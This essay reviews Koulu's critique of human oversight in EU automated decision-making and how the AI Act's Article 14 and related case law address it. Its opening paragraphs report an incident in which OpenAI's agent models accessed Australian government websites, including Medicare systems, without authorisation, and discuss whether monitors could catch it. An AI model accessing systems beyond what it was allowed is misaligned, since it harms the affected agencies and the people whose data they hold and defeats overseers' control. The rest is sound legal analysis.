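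OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to". It then said that "we" should have handled the response better, and apologised. OpenAI made its models the subject of the sentence about the break-in, and itself the subject only when it discussed the response. The account leaves out whoever decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards, which is the same omission Koulu found in the EU's texts.

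The Australian authorities did not rely on the wording to decide who was responsible. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. In November the government announced a regulator with power to penalise AI companies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government review also suggested making it an offence for companies not to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

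That proposal treats the model as the actor but holds the company responsible for what it does. Koulu's article treats calling software an actor as if it must excuse the software's makers, but a legislature can call software an actor and still hold its makers responsible. The proposal also avoids what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the blame falls on the employee who happened to be nearest the machine.

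The agent did not decide anyone's benefits or asylum claim, so the incident is weak evidence about the legitimacy of legal decisions. It does raise the problem of vagueness again, because a court applying the new offence would have to decide what counts as "reasonable steps", and a company might argue that it had assigned people to monitor its agents. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach after a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. No human team could read that many, so the court would need to ask what the monitors were able to catch.

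## What became of the argument after 2020?

Koulu returned to the subject later in 2020 with *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, an article in the *Maastricht Journal of European and Comparative Law*. She warns that human oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. Oversight is attractive partly because an office can easily prove that it took place, since software records who opened a file and which button they pressed. It is much harder to tell from those records whether the reviewer thought about the claim.

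The second article also discusses the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which the first had not covered. The White Paper gives four examples of oversight. A human might confirm a decision before it takes effect, so that only a person could reject an application for social security. A human might also review decisions afterwards, or monitor the running system and have a stop button available. Finally, engineers might build limits into the design. Koulu objects that the policy does not specify how the person and the system must interact for any of these measures to protect people.

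### What a human decision-maker adds

In the first article, Koulu mostly asked whether people can supervise machines. In the second, Koulu asks what people contribute to a fair legal decision, since nobody can judge whether oversight is meaningful without knowing that. Koulu names discretion and the experience of being heard.

Discretion is the freedom to weigh circumstances that a rule did not foresee. Suppose the benefits office's software works from last year's income, and a claimant lost her job last week. A caseworker with discretion could take the job loss into account. The law limits discretion because officials can use it arbitrarily, but also protects it because rigid rules go wrong in unusual cases. Software moves much of this discretion to its designers, who decide in advance which facts will count. A caseworker who becomes an overseer, able only to approve or reverse a result,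 has little discretion left. Koulu therefore suspects that turning decision-makers into overseers may speed up the loss of human judgement.

Being heard matters to claimants. Written reasons show them that someone considered their arguments, which matters most when they lose. Koulu also cites work by Lind and Tyler on the psychology of procedural justice, which suggests that people feel heard when they can speak their mind, whether or not they receive written reasons. This defines legitimacy more precisely than the first article did, because claimants are now owed a person who listens to them and can make an exception.

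Koulu concedes that courts and agencies already settle many routine cases with standard solutions, and that people debating automation forget that "the human is already out of the loop". In such cases, a human reviewer would not restore anything that software took away. Koulu doesn't work out in the article which decisions are routine enough to be made without discretion, or set a standard for meaningful oversight, despite criticising the EU for leaving that standard open.

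It does cite useful older evidence. Kenneth Laudon's 1974 study of computers in American public administration found that when a central authority outside an organisation set the goals, the computers were likely to be used to cut costs, strengthen central control and monitor staff. Organisations that set their own goals tended to improve the quality of their internal work. A law that requires a reviewer at the end of the process does not change who sets the goals.

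### From guidelines to binding law

Koulu expected the EU's soft law to shape later hard law, and it did. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in asylum cases, criminal proceedings and public services. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto note in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to the expert group's principles. But Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the final Act as a product of negotiation and lobbying that modified the group's recommendations.

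The expert group wanted oversight to protect human autonomy, but its stated purpose under Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* that the Act does not explicitly give autonomy as the goal. The change makes Koulu's doubts more pressing, because it is easier to tell when a reviewer has failed to reduce risk than when they have failed to protect autonomy. For example, a reviewer who misses most wrongful refusals has plainly not reduced the risk.

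No office has to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to software that helps decide on benefits, asylum or criminal cases, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment appears to have left the wording of Article 14, on human oversight, unchanged, since the Commission's proposal did not alter it.

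### Which gaps did the Act fill?

Koulu had found nothing in the EU's policy about whether or how overseers could do their work. Article 14(4) of the AI Act at least lists the tasks. The provider, meaning whoever develops a system or puts it on the market, must supply it in a way that lets overseers understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Schwemer and Koivisto object that the list presumes "almost superhuman capacities".

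The list is also weak because, like the expert group's definition of a human in the loop, it requires only that overseers be *able* to act. However, Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat that word as the legal standard, so a measure that changes nothing would not be enough. If courts agree, the Act will be stronger than Koulu feared.

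The Act improves on the guidelines' treatment of expertise. Article 26 obliges the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". The benefits office could no longer have an untrained temp oversee its refusals. It might still give a trained specialist only two minutes for each file, because the Act does not expressly require that overseers have enough time. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi consider this a serious omission. A claimant's lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes time, but a court would have to agree.

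The Act also doesn't specify when an overseer should step in. An overseer must be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", but Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi find it unclear what should trigger or increase human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice was more demanding in a case on software that screens airline passenger records. It held that member states must give the officials who review individual matches "clear and precise rules capable of providing guidance and support". A benefits ministry could write such rules too, for example by requiring a full review whenever a claimant's income has changed since the last tax return.

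Koulu's complaint that people were missing from EU policy largely no longer applies, because the AI Act gives duties to providers and deployers, and authorities can fine a provider who breaks Article 14. But the provider chooses the technical oversight measures without knowing how a particular office works, and the Act does not require provider and office to cooperate before the office first uses the system. *User accounts* (2024), which Koulu wrote with two co-authors, examines how the Act brings technological concepts such as "deployer" into public law. The word "deployer" does not convey that a benefits office is a public authority with duties to claimants.

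Shared control remains the largest gap. Article 14 of the AI Act is still written for a system that produces an output and a person who accepts or rejects it. It does little to address cases where a caseworker and the software produce a refusal together. The Court of Justice came closer to the problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender's final decision rests decisively on it, even if an employee has the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an office could meet all its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions as the GDPR defines them.

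Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring system, the subject of the same case, probably isn't an AI system as the Act defines one. Koulu was concerned with automated legal decisions of every kind, but Article 14 may not apply to a benefits office that runs simpler software.

### What can a clause about automation bias achieve?

In her first article, Koulu complained that EU policy ignored the research on human supervisors. In April 2021, the Commission named automation bias in the oversight article of its draft AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find almost nothing in the legislative history to explain why the drafters picked this bias and left out others, such as algorithm aversion.

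They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to display a notice, such as a line on the caseworker's screen about people's tendency to trust software too much. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues gives little reason to expect this to help much, since professionals followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice despite a warning. A notice could also lead overseers to reject too many results. Providers may prefer this because the Act treats only over-reliance as a fault, but it would harm people whose correct results are overturned.

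The clause also assigns the duty oddly, because Article 14 addresses only the provider. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the office controls workload, training and working conditions, all of which affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 can reasonably be read as giving the office a matching duty wherever it controls the causes.

Enforcement would be difficult even then. One mistaken approval does not show that a reviewer was biased, because unbiased reviewers also make mistakes, and re-enacting the office's work as an experiment would be too expensive for most lawsuits. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. The digital record is therefore more useful than Koulu allowed, since a log showing that a reviewer approved each refusal after four seconds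 would be good evidence against the office.

A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider of recruitment software counts a result as fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness in a difference of one person. Applying EU discrimination law might lead to a third answer. An expert can often check a decision on housing support by recalculating the entitlement, but there is no outside measure of correctness for a court judgment, so only another legal procedure, such as an appeal, can settle whether it was right.

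Some systems are exempt from the clause because a human is involved. Under Article 6(3), software in a sensitive field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers software that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider judges this itself before launch. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such software too. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it probably would not help a supplier whose software scores benefit claimants. The exemption is still a clear case of what Koulu feared, because promising a human reviewer helps to exempt a system from the rules on whether human review works.

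### Who took up the argument?

Koulu's influence is hard to trace because both articles date from 2020, so "Koulu 2020" can mean either. Larsson's 2021 article on EU AI governance lists "Human control over automation" among its references. Laux and Ruschemeier cite only the other article, for the point that people and technology interact in more complex ways than expected.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi confuse Koulu's two 2020 articles. They cite "Koulu, 2020, p.41" for doubts about whether oversight is feasible. Those doubts do appear on page 41 of "Human control over automation", but the bibliography lists only the other article, which runs from page 720 to page 735. They also cite Koulu among writers who suggest that oversight aims to preserve human autonomy. Koulu reports this as the EU's aim, but a reader could easily take it for Koulu's own recommendation. Finally, they list Koulu in a literature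 that has overlooked how human involvement is supposed to make decisions fairer under Article 14. Article 14 did not exist when Koulu wrote, and the work in their bibliography is largely about what people add to a fair decision.

The closest continuation comes from Koivisto. Koivisto and Schwemer write that oversight may become "an empty shell" and criticise the EU's habit of trusting humans simply because their flaws are familiar. Koivisto has also written an article about "new humans" in EU technology law, people whom the law puts in charge of a machine because they are not machines, whatever their training or office. Leiden University (2026) lists the article as under review in April 2026 and describes its proposal to treat both software and human legal work as "legal technologies". This would remove the human/machine dichotomy instead of refining it.

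None of this is independent support, because Koulu and Koivisto are colleagues who have developed this line of thought together. In the first article, Koulu thanks Koivisto for comments on a draft. The essay with Schwemer relies on a forthcoming work by Koulu and Koivisto for its remarks on the dichotomy and does not cite the 2020 article.

Krištofík's article of 31 August 2026 is better evidence that others can reach the same criticism independently. It criticizes the human/machine dichotomy in both the expert group's texts and the AI Act, and does not list Koulu in its bibliography. It starts from posthumanist philosophy, which questions the special place of human beings in Western thought. Much as Koulu did, Krištofík overstates what the guidelines require, reading them as a guarantee of oversight "extensively and at all times" despite the expert group's caveat about intervening in every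 decision. Krištofík also proposes a different remedy, which is for the law to treat people and AI as parts of one network and to oversee AI less rigidly. This would leave a refused claimant unsure who in the network has to answer her.

### The case for repairing oversight

None of these writers sets out to refute Koulu. Those who come closest to opposing the argument accept the evidence about poor supervision but still want to improve oversight. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi call human oversight "not a panacea" but a crucial part of AI governance, because a person may correct a system's bias, can be held responsible when a system cannot, and may respond with empathy to someone's circumstances.

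Only the first reason depends on catching errors, so weak experimental results do not undermine the other two. The second risks leaving the overseer to take the blame for a system that others built and bought, a danger Koulu had already raised, drawing on Elish. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi recognise this danger. They describe appointed overseers as the weakest link and want the organisation to take on more of the burden. The third reason is close to Koulu's account of discretion, but it requires an overseer who can meet the claimant or at least read her letter.

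Goldenfein (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that it is difficult to show that oversight achieves any of its usual goals in practice, including better performance, human agency and clear responsibility. Goldenfein goes too far in writing that studies "consistently" find no improvement in performance, given the results from child protection and the Los Angeles debt cases. But the overseer's purpose has to be settled first, because a reviewer who is there to catch miscalculations needs different training and powers from one who is there to listen.

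Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi propose that providers and deployers plan oversight together before the system goes live, give overseers enough time by the standards of their field, and write down when they must intervene. Overseers could also form their own view of a case before seeing the software's recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier would use the Act's harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help companies comply, to base oversight on current research into how people work with AI. They would prefer to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators will require anything so expensive, so their fallback is a checklist that psychologists have verified. Langer and colleagues' warning about checklists would also apply to this one.

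Laux and Ruschemeier chose standards partly because they thought in 2025 that the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The EU amended it a year later. Legislators could have used the amendment to require sufficient time or testing, but instead gave organisations longer to prepare.

Cost is the main obstacle to all these repairs. Having an official decide each case before seeing the software's recommendation may be worth the expense for asylum rulings or prison sentences. But an office with a backlog of housing claims will want to review only a sample, or only the refusals, and it would then have to show that those cases include the errors it wants to catch.
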